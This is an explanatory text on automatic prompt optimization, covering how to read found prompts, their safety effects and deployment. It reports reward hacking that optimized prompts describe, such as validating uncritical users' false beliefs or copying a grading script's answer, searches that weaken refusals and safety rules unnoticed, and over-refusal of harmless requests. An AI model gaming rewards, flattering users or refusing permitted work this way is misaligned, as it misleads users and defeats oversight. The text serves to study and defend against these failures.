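Sometimes none of the phrases in the final prompt may explain why it scored well. In one of the smaller tests in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Mistral 7B got 20% of mathematics questions right without a system message and 30% with one that asked it to answer the question and added "This will be fun!" But the test had only ten questions, so the difference is one answer. Another message with the same ending, which also called the model highly intelligent, scored 20%. These results don't show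 that cheerfulness helps, but an automatic search that compared the messages on so few questions could easily have kept the phrase.

If an odd sentence still helps on many new examples, a developer can change its details to see which ones matter. If the score stays the same when the journalist covers cricket instead of ice hockey, then ice hockey was filler, like the filler in gibberish prompts, and the useful part may be the role of a sports journalist. If a careful paraphrase of the whole sentence removes the improvement, the model is responding to something other than the meaning a person would see in it.

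### Prompts that describe how they exploit the score

Biddulph and Carroll make the best case for readable prompts in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026). They study reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Reinforcement learning stores such a strategy in the model's parameters, where people can't read it, and the model's written reasoning may or may not reveal it. A prompt search changes only the prompt, so whatever it learns must be somewhere in the text.

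They ran GEPA and reinforcement learning on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

| Task | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer | The model earns the reward by following the hint |
| Conversations with users who have false or speculative beliefs | The model earns the reward by agreeing with users who have followed AI advice uncritically, but not with users who check it |
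| Building chains of linked words, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE, and then criticizing them | A judge model reads the criticism, so admitting a weak link can lower the reward |

Biddulph and Carroll compared prompts and models trained by reinforcement learning that led to exploitation of the reward about equally often. In all three tasks, most of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the strategy, while the trained models' written reasoning mentioned it less consistently.

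In the conversation task, one prompt divided users into "The Skeptic", who consults professionals and checks facts, and "The Believer", who follows advice without review. Its instructions were to debunk the Skeptic's suspicions and validate the Believer's. The models trained by reinforcement learning behaved similarly, but their reasoning very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to trust.

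Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks that they expected to favour the prompts, and these did, because a model can exploit the reward in them without reasoning about it in writing. They note that exploits in programming tasks usually show up in the written reasoning, because they take planning. They had also planted the flaws in the score themselves, so they knew what to look for in the prompts. A developer who doesn't know of a flaw has to recognize it from the prompt's description.

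### Shortening the prompt and removing the exploit

Useless instructions can make the important ones hard to find. The Skeptic and Believer prompt also contained rules about bold text, headings, greetings and paragraph length. Biddulph and Carroll used an automatic method to delete passages that did not contribute to the reward. The shortened version lost nearly all the formatting rules and mainly kept the division of users into two groups and the replies for each.

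They also tried what they call sanitizing, in which a language model deletes only the passages that describe the exploit. The exploit generally became less frequent, the original, flawed score fell, and a measure of what they actually wanted rose. The remaining instructions included legitimate advice, such as how to find the best answer. A developer can't use the original score to judge this kind of edit, because it rewards the exploit and would favour putting the deleted passages back.

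Repairing the score as well is often better. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* suggests removing accidental hints from the questions and hiding the model's commentary from the judge. A new search would then not be rewarded for finding those exploits again.

### What a clean-looking prompt can hide

Deleting the description of an exploit from the prompt does not always stop the model from using it. In a few cases, other phrases still encouraged the behaviour, although less than the full prompt had. In the multiple-choice task, some of the hints looked like a grading script, and the sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the script's answer more often. In the conversation task, an instruction to use words like "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of the unwanted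 behaviour can have the same effect without any instruction. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could notice such passages, since a search returns only one prompt to check.

The prompt may also leave out an exploit that the task model was already using. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often wrote no criticism of its chains even before the search, so the prompt didn't need an added instruction to omit it. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by changing the request to ask for as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. The final prompt shows only what the search added to the model's behaviour, so someone also has to read the outputs from the seed prompt.

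A third limit is that reinforcement learning earned a higher reward than any prompt in two of the three tasks. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, or GEPA may not have found them. Showing the proposer model example answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap, even without that model's reasoning. A prompt without signs of an exploit is therefore weak evidence that the score has no flaws. Running several searches would give stronger evidence, because each may find a different exploit.

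Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely unreadable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless somebody trains the proposer model to write that way. However, it may be enough for the developer to ask the proposer for unreadable prompts. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) asks a model to design system prompts in which 65% to 90% of the tokens are gibberish, for use with difficult science questions.

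### A procedure for reading a prompt

These results suggest a way to check a prompt that combines reading with experiments:

1. Mark everything that differs from the seed and divide the prompt into passages. For each passage, write down what it should change and for which inputs. Have a program look for answers copied from the training examples.
2. Delete one passage at a time, run the shortened prompt on the same examples, and count the recoveries and regressions. Use examples that the search has not seen, but not the final test set.
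3. Delete the passages that seemed to do nothing all at once, in case some of them duplicate one another.
4. Reword any passage that helps for no obvious reason, and change its incidental details.
5. Compare the outputs with the predictions from step 1. Then look at outputs that differ from the seed's and ask whether any passage explains the difference. Read some of the seed's own outputs too.
6. After removing an exploit, measure what the task is really for, and check that the behaviour has stopped.

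Step 3 is necessary because two passages can duplicate each other. Suppose the shop's prompt contains both the refund rule and a worked example of a refund on a lost parcel, and it gets 164 of 200 new messages right. Removing only the rule lowers the score to 163, and removing only the example leaves it at 164, so neither seems to matter. Removing both lowers it to 146, which shows that either passage can make up for the loss of the other.

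Deleting each of a prompt's 12 passages in turn and testing the result on 200 messages takes 2,400 rollouts, and testing combinations of deletions takes more. Even if none of the passages matters, 12 independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one result that looks significant at the 5% level, so any passage that seems important needs a second test on other messages. A passage with no effect on the score may still be necessary, like the shop's rule about injuries.

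Reading a prompt isn't enough to tell whether the answers copied into it are useful. GEPA's mathematics prompt includes a competition problem with its answer, 41/800, which looks like memorization and would inflate the score on that problem. But copied answers can also work as demonstrations. In the deep-research study, removing them from the best prompt erased much of its gain on new topics. Before deleting such passages, a developer can score the prompt with and without them on unrelated examples to see whether they help beyond the questions they came from.

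Comparing predictions with outputs also tests rules that merely sound plausible. Suppose the shop's search has added the sentence "Messages in capital letters are usually about delivery." This may have been true of the 50 validation messages, and deleting the sentence might lower the score on them. The staff can take billing complaints that the model sorts correctly, put them in capitals and run them again. If the model labels them as delivery, it is following the rule, and the shop should remove the sentence.

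## Checking the prompt against safety rules

Suppose the online shop also has a model write replies to its customers. Three safeguards could help prevent harmful replies. The prompt could include a rule never to give out another customer's address. The company that trained the model has probably taught it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with card fraud. A separate filter, usually another model, could check each reply and block any that contains personal data. A prompt search can edit only the prompt, but its edits can interfere with all three safeguards.

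### What a search does to each guardrail

A search can delete a rule in the prompt, reword it or add text that outweighs it. In Acharya and colleagues' experiment, the escalation rule lost much of its effect even when the search could not change its wording.

A new prompt may also make the model less likely to refuse, despite its training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a search for a better coding workflow, an arrangement of several model calls. The search scored workflows only on their success at ordinary programming problems. After 20 rounds, the system's refusal rate for harmful coding requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the new workflow looked harmless. The search could change more than prompt wording, so the wording alone may not explain the drop.

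When a separate filter is used, the search can choose a prompt that leads to text the filter blocks. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) compares several filters for AI agents, including one that blocked a harmless web search for the name of the Zodiac killer, so the agent gave no answer. If the filter isn't running during a prompt search, blocked answers like this don't affect the score. The shop's search might copy real messages into the prompt as demonstrations, including customers' addresses. If the model then repeated an address in some replies, the filter would block them, and those customers would get no reply even though the prompt had scored well.

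### How the score affects refusals

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested how the choice of score affects harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. The researchers ran TextGrad for 50 steps with GPT-4.1 as both the task model and the proposer model, starting from "You are a helpful assistant." The searches used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and the test used 300 others.

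| Score that the search tried to raise | Harmful compliance with the seed | Harmful compliance at the worst step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 |
| A narrower helpfulness score | 0.08 | 0.24 | +0.16 |

The first two scores come from the same reward model, which was trained to rate answers on several qualities. Zhao and colleagues attribute the different results to safety being mixed into the general helpfulness score. After the first batch of harmful requests, the proposer model rewrote the prompt to put safety first, and the helpfulness score rose over the search. People who rate answers often consider a refusal the better response to a harmful request, and a reward model can learn that preference from their ratings. A correctness score probably gives less credit for refusing, so prompts that made the model answer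 could raise that score more.

The table shows the worst of 50 steps, because a search could stop at any of them. Picking the worst step inflates the figure by chance, just as picking the best candidate inflates its score. With 300 requests and a true rate of 7%, chance would add only about 3 points, too little to explain a rise of 18. Using the worst step also strengthens the first result, because even the worst step with the helpfulness score was slightly safer than the seed. But a developer would deploy only one prompt, which might be much safer than the worst one.

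The training requests were also all harmful. Most products receive few such requests, so a proposer model would usually be less likely to write anything about them. The experiment shows that the score can have a large effect, but the shop can't use it to estimate how much harm its own search would cause. The shop can check its score by scoring a few refusals of harmful requests alongside answers that comply. If the compliant answers score higher, the search can raise the score by weakening refusals.

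Zhao and colleagues also found that corrupted feedback could raise harmful compliance further. Clearly marking where untrusted text begins and ends reduced this effect.

### Refusing more often or telling requests apart

These two experiments tested safety only on harmful requests. If a new prompt makes the model refuse more of them, it may have become better at recognizing harm, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

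$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. A higher $d'$ means that refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better. A lower $c$ means that the model refuses more readily.

Suppose a search has produced three prompts with these refusal rates:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
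|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 93% | 16% | 2.5 | −0.2 |

B is no better than A at separating harmful requests from safe ones, and it refuses almost twice as many safe requests. A test on harmful requests alone would still rate B and C equally.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, including ones that encouraged answering, refusing or asking for clarification. After allowing for differences between models and for how specific the prompts were, the kind of prompt accounted for 28.6% of the remaining variation in $c$ but only 8.0% of that in $d'$. All 13 models refused more readily with prompts that encouraged refusal than with those that encouraged answering.

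More specific instructions had a similar effect. Average $c$ fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.363 with prompts that gave explicit conditions and a default for uncertain cases, while average $d'$ hardly changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. At these averages, a model given the more specific prompts would refuse 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of safe ones instead of 4.6%.

A safety instruction can have a much larger downside than that. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a system prompt that asked the model to consider the possible harm of combining pieces of information. The prompt made all three models tested safer, but GPT-5.2 also refused 13.3% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 2.3%.

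None of this proves that a search can't raise $d'$. Gupta and Tanwisuth chose prompts to represent different priorities, not to maximize $d'$, and they leave open whether a search could improve both measures at once. A small model labeled the responses, and its final labels matched a person's on only 72 of 105 responses from the three strongest models. Those three models received only 28 to 30 requests for each prompt. The analysis also counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, although asking one may be the best response to an unclear request.

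### Safety as a second objective

A developer can put safety into the score, preferably in a form that penalizes needless refusals. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, searched for the code around a model, including its prompts, by maximizing

$$R = \text{accuracy} + \text{safety} - \lambda\,\text{tokens},$$

with $\lambda$ set so that saving 1,000 tokens is worth one percentage point of accuracy. On their safety tasks, a request may be harmful for one user and harmless for another, such as a request to buy tequila from someone with hepatitis. The safety score is the average of two rates: how often the model refuses the unsafe requests and how often it helps with the matching safe ones. A model that refused everything would score 0.5, as would a model that refused nothing. Prompts A, B and C above would score 0.84, 0.81 and 0.885.

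The search reached a safety score of 0.781, compared with 0.569 for a version that left out safety and cost. Among the methods that searched only for prompts, TextGrad scored highest at 0.747, followed by GEPA at 0.669 and MIPROv2 at 0.641. Accuracy was also higher with the full search, averaging 0.539 on seven other tasks, compared with 0.478 for the version that left out safety and cost. Some of the safety improvement came from giving the proposer model written safety guidance, since the safety score fell to 0.716 without it.

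The search found a program that classifies the user's profile in a separate model call, then decides how to respond. It was better than ordinary step-by-step prompting both at refusing unsafe requests and at helping with safe ones, so it was better at telling them apart. An extra check like this may achieve what changes in wording rarely did in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments, but a search that can only rewrite one prompt couldn't add it.

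*Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024) had already applied the idea to prompts alone. Its method, SoS, rewrites prompts using criticism of how they perform on one objective until that stops helping, then does the same for the other. It ranks the results by a weighted sum of task accuracy and the share of safe answers to 150 harmful questions. On a task about animals, its best prompt for GPT-3.5 scored 99% on both. PhaseEvo, an evolutionary search for accuracy alone, reached 96% accuracy but only 48% safe answers. Promptbreeder also ignores safety, but its prompt for the same task reached 100% accuracy and 96% safe answers.

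### Safety as a hard limit

On a spelling task, accuracy and safety conflicted. The table shows four of SoS's five best prompts for that task and omits the fifth, which was no better than D on either measure. The last two columns show weighted sums of accuracy and the share of safe answers.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Unsafe answers, of 150 | Equal weights | 75% accuracy, 25% safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
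| A | 0.61 | 10 | 0.772 | 0.691 |
| B | 0.64 | 15 | 0.770 | 0.705 |
| C | 0.68 | 26 | 0.753 | 0.717 |
| D | 0.69 | 30 | 0.745 | 0.718 |

With equal weights, A scores highest. A developer who cares more about the task might choose the weights in the last column, and then D scores highest, although a fifth of its answers to harmful questions were unsafe. Under those weights, one point of accuracy makes up for three points of safety. D is 5 points higher than B on accuracy and 10 points lower on safety, so its weighted sum is higher.

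Suppose the developer instead allows at most 10% unsafe answers and picks the most accurate prompt within that limit. The limit excludes C and D, which leaves B as the most accurate. A weighted sum would also pick B if accuracy had between about 53% and 65% of the weight, but the developer could work out that range only after seeing the results. A limit is easier to set in advance, because the developer only has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

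B only just meets the limit, though. With 15 unsafe answers out of 150, its true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 16%, which is another reason to set a stricter limit for the search. The limit also doesn't cover refusals of harmless requests, which need a separate limit.

A limit on the search can protect usefulness as well as safety. Kachuee and colleagues used automatic search to write the prompts for three of MAS-Guard's filters. Two detect malicious instructions, one in users' messages and the other in tool results. The third detects actions that the user did not ask for. The search maximized balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad cases a filter catches and the share of harmless cases it lets through. It accepted a prompt only if the filter wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless cases.

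Without that limit, a filter that caught 95% of attacks and flagged 4% of harmless messages would score higher than one that caught 85% and flagged 1%, because balanced accuracy gives the two rates equal weight even when attacks are rare. If a service received 100 attacks among 100,000 messages, the first filter would stop 10 more attacks but block about 3,000 more harmless messages.

Kachuee and colleagues also prevented the search from changing the evaluation code, listed the parts it could edit, and used 2,200 examples from datasets that they kept out of the final tests. Depending on the model, the complete system reduced successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3% and kept performance on ordinary tasks within the range they set. The result doesn't show how much the search contributed, because the system includes other safeguards and they did not compare the filters with versions that used hand-written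 prompts.

### When the safety check makes mistakes

Objectives and limits both depend on how well the developer can measure safety. Usually another model decides which answers are unsafe, and it misses some. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied what happens when a system generates several answers, discards those that fail a safety filter, and returns the one with the highest reward. If the unsafe answers that get past the filter tend to have high rewards, generating more answers makes it more likely that the system returns one of them. In an extreme case, 1% of all answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe answer. The chance of returning one is then at least

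$$1 - 0.99^N,$$

which is 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500.

The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues filtered answers from a small open model and checked the returned answers with a second classifier. The share it flagged as unsafe rose from 9.1% with one answer per request to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model, the share fell to 6.8%, because that model tended to rank the safe answers higher. Choosing the best of many answers is therefore dangerous only when the score favours unsafe answers that the filter missed.

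Wachi and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and chose among answers, and nobody has yet shown the same effect for a search that chooses among prompts. Their theory also assumes that the answers are independent, whereas a prompt search uses the scores of earlier candidates to write new ones. They suspect that such feedback could make the problem worse, but they did not test this.

A search that tries many prompts can find an unsafe one that passes the safety check by luck. Suppose a candidate prompt gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests, and the shop rejects any candidate that fails even once in 50 tests. The candidate has a 7.7% chance of passing. If the search produces 20 such candidates and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 80%. If ignoring a safety rule also raises the task score, the search is likely to return a prompt that breaks the rule.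 To avoid this, the shop should test the final prompt on harmful requests that the search has not used, and preferably have people or a different judge model check the answers.

### Testing safety after the search

A final safety test works much like the gates for format and citation rules. The developer runs the seed and the new prompt on the same set of harmful requests and similar-looking harmless ones, then compares $d'$, $c$ and the refusal rates. The filters should be on, so that the test also measures how many harmless replies they block.

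Even a large test of this kind can miss a weakened guardrail if other guardrails compensate for it. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) demonstrated this with an agent whose notes contained login details for several people. Four written rules prohibited the agent from using somebody else's details. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the task model, two of these rules were each enough to prevent nearly all misuse, so deleting one made almost no visible difference.

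So and colleagues then deleted rules one at a time and used various tests to decide whether to accept each deletion. In one run, the test also rejected any deletion that caused new misuse in its sample of tasks, but three in a row still passed. The remaining instructions led to misuse in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model.

Measuring the gain in task performance more precisely did not solve the problem. In a second environment, one safety rule lowered task success by 15 points. With a significance test on 20 tasks at a time, all six runs kept their protection. With 40, all six lost it, because the larger sample made it easier to detect the real gain in task score from removing the rule.

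In another test, So and colleagues ran GEPA three times with a score that measured only task success. GEPA kept every safety rule word for word, but two of the three final sets of instructions still led to misuse with a weaker model.

They recommend either locking the safety text or removing one safeguard at a time and testing whether the others still prevent harm. The shop has both a rule and a filter against giving out addresses, so it could switch off the filter and run its test requests once with the seed prompt and once with the new one. If the model gives out addresses more often with the new prompt, the search has weakened the rule and the filter was hiding it.

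## Deploying and maintaining a found prompt

The online shop now has a prompt that sorts new messages more accurately than the seed, still follows the shop's other rules and leaves its safeguards intact. The staff know this only under their test conditions. After release, the provider may update or withdraw the model, and customers will write about things that the examples didn't cover. Someone may cut answers off by lowering the output limit to save money, or change the program that reads the category names. The employee who ran the search may leave without anyone else knowing why the prompt mentions lost parcels.

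A prompt's gain can disappear when only the inputs change. In the chess study by Lesort and colleagues, the best search raised the puzzle accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, from 26% to 34%. The model then played up to ten moves from common opening positions against a chess engine. With the new prompt, its moves were on average 0.53 pawns worse than the engine's choice, compared with 0.56 before, which is not a significant difference. Solving a puzzle depends on spotting a tactic, while games also include many balanced positions.

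### Moving a prompt to another model

Lesort and colleagues also took the best prompt for each of seven models and ran it unchanged on the other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. These counts include a good deal of noise because some of the changes are tiny. The smallest gain from the most portable prompt, for example, was 0.18 points, or about one puzzle in 559.

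That prompt came from a search on Jev 1.13, a weak chess player that picks from the list of legal moves instead of writing text. The prompt helped all seven other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% that the best method averaged when it searched on DeepSeek itself. The prompt for Flash Lite had produced the largest gain on its own model, but it lowered accuracy on five of the other seven.

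Demonstrations (worked examples in the prompt) may explain some of this. All four methods that clearly helped Flash Lite can add them, and two of the four add nothing else. One of those two cut the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, from 31.7% to 23.2%, even though the examples came from Luna's own successful answers.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They ran GEPA separately for 11 models on ANLI, where the task is to decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. When they gave each model the prompts found for the others, accuracy on 400 questions fell by an average of 1.4 points. About 90% of answers stayed the same, so a prompt found for another model typically changed around 38 answers, with a net loss of five or six correct ones.

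The two results are closer than they look, because one is a count of rises and falls and the other is an average. The chess prompts also had advantages. Each was the best of up to 18 searches, chosen by its score on the same puzzles later used to measure transfer, whereas each ANLI prompt came from a single GEPA run. The chess seed was one sentence with no advice on how to find a move, so general advice, such as checking forcing moves first, could help almost any model. The ANLI prompts may have corrected mistakes specific to one model.

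Other tests are just as mixed. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) reports that prompts evolved on Qwen3 8B mostly still helped when the same model reasoned at length first, and on two models from other families. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's final prompt was the best of those tested on DeepSeek-V3.2, but a hand-written request for step-by-step reasoning beat it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both algebra and science. Those scores differ by multiples of 2.8 points, which suggests that each subject had only about 36 questions.

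I expect a fact about the task, such as the shop's refund policy, to transfer to a new model better than a phrase that corrects one model's tendencies, but none of these studies distinguished between the two.

### When a provider retires a model

Keeping a prompt is risky even when the replacement model comes from the same provider, as it usually does. In Chlenski and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave very similar answers (squared correlation of 0.84), but new prompts changed the two models' answers in nearly unrelated ways (squared correlation below 0.1). These figures are rough because OpenAI's API often left out the probabilities needed to calculate them.

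Commercial products have had to change models about once a year, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026). *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined 5,139 code changes on GitHub that appeared to move an application off a retiring model. For models that had already shut down, an estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. Developers with longer notice were late less often. About 13% were late when they had one year's notice for an OpenAI service, compared with 89% for Anthropic models with 60 to 114 days' notice.

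Only 8% of the developers' descriptions mentioned a change to the prompt, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression test. Some developers probably ran tests without saying so, and many GitHub projects have few users. Still, most developers seem to have changed little besides the model's name. Failures were sometimes invisible. For example, one application caught the error from the missing model and identified every user's dog as a golden retriever.

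A replacement model that works can still need different instructions. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at the bank Nubank. GPT-4.1 looked up a customer's data before answering, even without an explicit instruction. GPT-5 did so only after the team added a rule to use the tools first. After that, the agent did better than before on nearly every measure, although its answers were wordier.

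This is why *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* recommends adapting the prompt before judging a new model. In the tests in *ESPO*, Qwen3 32B scored 15.0% on school arithmetic with the default prompt. GEPA raised this to 35.4%, and ESPO's search raised it to 91.4%, mainly by correcting the form of the answer. Somebody who had tried only the default prompt would have rejected a model that could do the task.

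A new search can make it faster to move a prompt to another model. Wang and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, describe a Dropbox system that rates a document's relevance to a query from 1 to 5. Its prompt worked well on OpenAI's o3 but poorly on the cheaper gpt-oss-120b. GEPA reduced the error, measured against people's ratings, from 8.83 to 4.86. Adapting the prompt took one or two days instead of one or two weeks. Wang and Meyerzon don't say whether the errors were measured on examples the search had already used.

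They also tried a much smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. With the original prompt, 358 of its 856 answers were not valid JSON, so no program could read them. MIPROv2 reduced that to 9. The model's ratings were still too poor for the most demanding uses, but the team found this out quickly.

One product may need several such tests. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that a single user question can pass through separate prompts for safety checking, classification, query rewriting, answering and formatting, and that a new model can affect each of them.

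### The running cost of a longer prompt

Suppose a search lengthens the shop's prompt from 200 to 2,000 tokens. A million calls then use 1.8 billion more input tokens. At $0.20 per million input tokens, the price Lesort and colleagues give for GPT-5.6 Luna, this adds $360. At ten times that price, it adds $3,600. If the longer prompt is 8 points more accurate, it sorts 80,000 more messages correctly, so even $3,600 is less than five cents per additional correct message. If it were only a tenth of a point more accurate, it would not be worth the added cost.

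These figures don't include caching discounts. Many providers charge less for text that repeats at the start of successive requests. To get the discount, the shop has to put its fixed instructions before the customer's message and keep them identical in every call. A search that moves the message to the top can therefore raise the bill even if the prompt stays the same length.

A prompt's effect on answer length can matter more for cost than the prompt's own length. In one study, Muse Spark 1.2 wrote more than 8,000 tokens per chess move with the seed prompt, and the best prompt reduced its total cost. Costs rose for the other models in the study.

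Repeated searches make a prompt longer. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), an agent's system prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one round of GEPA and to 195 after a second. Much of the added text was lessons about individual benchmark tasks, including exact file paths. The second round kept all the earlier lessons and added more.

In *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the proposer model cleans up the prompt after five rejected rewrites in a row, merging duplicate instructions and replacing details of single cases with general advice. A developer can ask a model for the same cleanup once, just before release, and then test the shorter prompt against the original.

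### How organizations use prompt search

Dropbox restricts its prompt searches more when mistakes would affect more systems. For a new, cheaper model, Wang and Meyerzon let the optimizer rewrite the whole prompt. Early candidates copied usernames and phrases from the examples, and some changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3, so the team added instructions against both. For the o3 version, which several other systems relied on, people explained the judge's mistakes, and the team condensed each explanation into one line, such as a rule to mark down documents more than a year old. The optimizer could only choose which of these lines to include in the prompt.

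Dropbox's chat agent deals more directly with users. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes how the team first tuned the models that judge the agent's responses to agree with human reviewers. GEPA then proposed changes to the agent's system prompt, and the team replayed old internal conversations with the current prompt and each candidate. They limited most edits to small additions, and a program checked every candidate's structure, completeness, size and effect on caching.

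After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26% and answers that missed a key part of the request fell by 13%. Total token use fell by 5.4%. The post doesn't report user ratings. If the judges that guided the search also counted the failures after launch, part of the improvement may come from the prompt fitting those judges rather than from better answers.

Nubank uses GEPA only to improve the prompts of the judges that check its customer support agent's conversations. Experts write the agent's own instructions in separate modules, each with its own version number. One judge's accuracy rose from 58% to 73%. Another's rose from 69% to 89%, but always giving the more common verdict would have scored 78%. The test had about 27 conversations, so the difference between 78% and 89% is three conversations.

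The bank releases each new version to 1–5% of customers first. Across 11 versions of an agent for card deliveries, those that failed fewer of the judges' checks also got better ratings from customers. The best versions scored 37 points higher than the first on a measure of satisfaction. This gain can't be attributed directly to prompt search, because the later versions also had new tools, including one for reissuing a card. Prompt search helped the team decide which versions were worth trying on customers.

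The next two systems keep changing prompts during use. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025) describes one that summarizes and sorts letters from the public about projects under environmental review in the United States. For each call, the system picks a prompt at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$, where $L$ is the prompt's average loss and $\beta$ sets how strongly the system favours prompts with lower loss. It also sometimes writes a new prompt. Because it may use different prompts for two letters from the same day, it records every prompt, input and output, and experts can trace a summary back to the letters and rate each step.

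The published test ran without any expert ratings. In the 1,616 letters tested, experts had selected 74% of the sentences that the system quoted, but the system quoted only 23% of the sentences that experts had selected. Experts tend to mark long passages, which explains part of the gap. The system sorted concerns into the experts' categories with 38% precision. People can audit the system, but the test doesn't show how much their corrections would improve it.

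*SAGE* (2026) describes a loop that tests prompts on real users. Up to three candidates that pass a clinical review run beside the current prompt for about 48 hours, and each prompt's score is the share of users who return the next day. The loop drops candidates that do worse on tests of safety or flattery, then adopts the one with the largest gain in returning users, however small. If three candidates are only as good as the current prompt and all four measurements are equally noisy, one of the three will come out ahead three times in four. Requiring a minimum gain would prevent many of these pointless changes, each of which needs new tests.

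### OpenAI's prompt optimizer

Some providers offer a tool that rewrites a prompt on request. Câmara, Slot and Zavrel (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, compared OpenAI's tool with TextGrad and GEPA on a system that answers research questions in computer science. They started once from one-line prompts and once from prompts that experts at their company had refined for more than a year. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

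| Method | From one-line prompts | From expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.513 | 0.667 |
| OpenAI's optimizer | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| TextGrad | 0.654 | 0.672 |
| GEPA | 0.685 | 0.670 |
| GEPA with instructions written for this task | 0.705 | 0.701 |

Câmara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's tool did worse because it had access to neither the scores nor the records of what the system had done. Using it is therefore closer to asking a model for a better prompt than to running a search. The tool still improved a carelessly written prompt and needed no labelled examples, so it may be a reasonable first step for someone who has none.

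One small model, GPT-4.1 mini, did the task, wrote the prompts and judged the answers. The test had only 50 questions, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance. The gap of about 0.10 between OpenAI's tool and GEPA when starting from one-line prompts is less likely to be, though Câmara and colleagues report no significance tests.

### Human-written and machine-written prompts

*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers that make claims about system prompts and found no agreement on who should write them. Some report that automatic methods produce prompts that perform better and are ready to use. Others warn that such prompts drift from their intended meaning or are easier for outsiders to extract. Supporters of human authors cite expertise and readability, while critics say that writing by hand takes more work and offers no systematic way to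 improve.

The review collects claims and doesn't test which side is right. The deployment accounts suggest that teams usually combine human input with automated search, as at Dropbox, where people supplied the rules and a search selected among them. More importantly, Neumann and colleagues argue that readable text, whoever wrote it, is not evidence of how a model behaves. They warn that organizations can satisfy a disclosure rule with a well-worded prompt that the model follows only some of the time.

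Regulation gives developers little help with maintaining prompts. Companies that follow the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models are expected to show evaluators the system prompts of their most advanced models. Neumann and colleagues note that the code doesn't require version numbers, a change log or a new evaluation when the prompt changes. An Australian government trial of AI in procurement does include plans to control changes to its models, prompts and data sets.

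### A release procedure

No published standard covers all of this, but a team can assemble a workable procedure from these accounts and the tests in earlier sections:

1. **Record what produced the prompt.** Save the examples and how the team divided them, the scoring code, any judge model with its own prompt, and the full text of the seed and the final prompt. Add the exact model version, the output limit and the test scores of both prompts. For every accepted edit, note the errors that prompted it and the change in score. The shop's entry for the refund rule would list the misclassified messages about lost parcels.
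2. **Get approval from the people responsible for the content.** At the shop, the head of customer service can confirm that the refund rule is company policy, and whoever handles privacy can check for copied addresses. A second engineer should review the tests, because the person who ran the search has a reason to want it to succeed.
3. **Release to a small share of users.** Keep the old prompt running for everyone else, and have people read a sample of the new answers. A failure that affects 1% of messages has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300.
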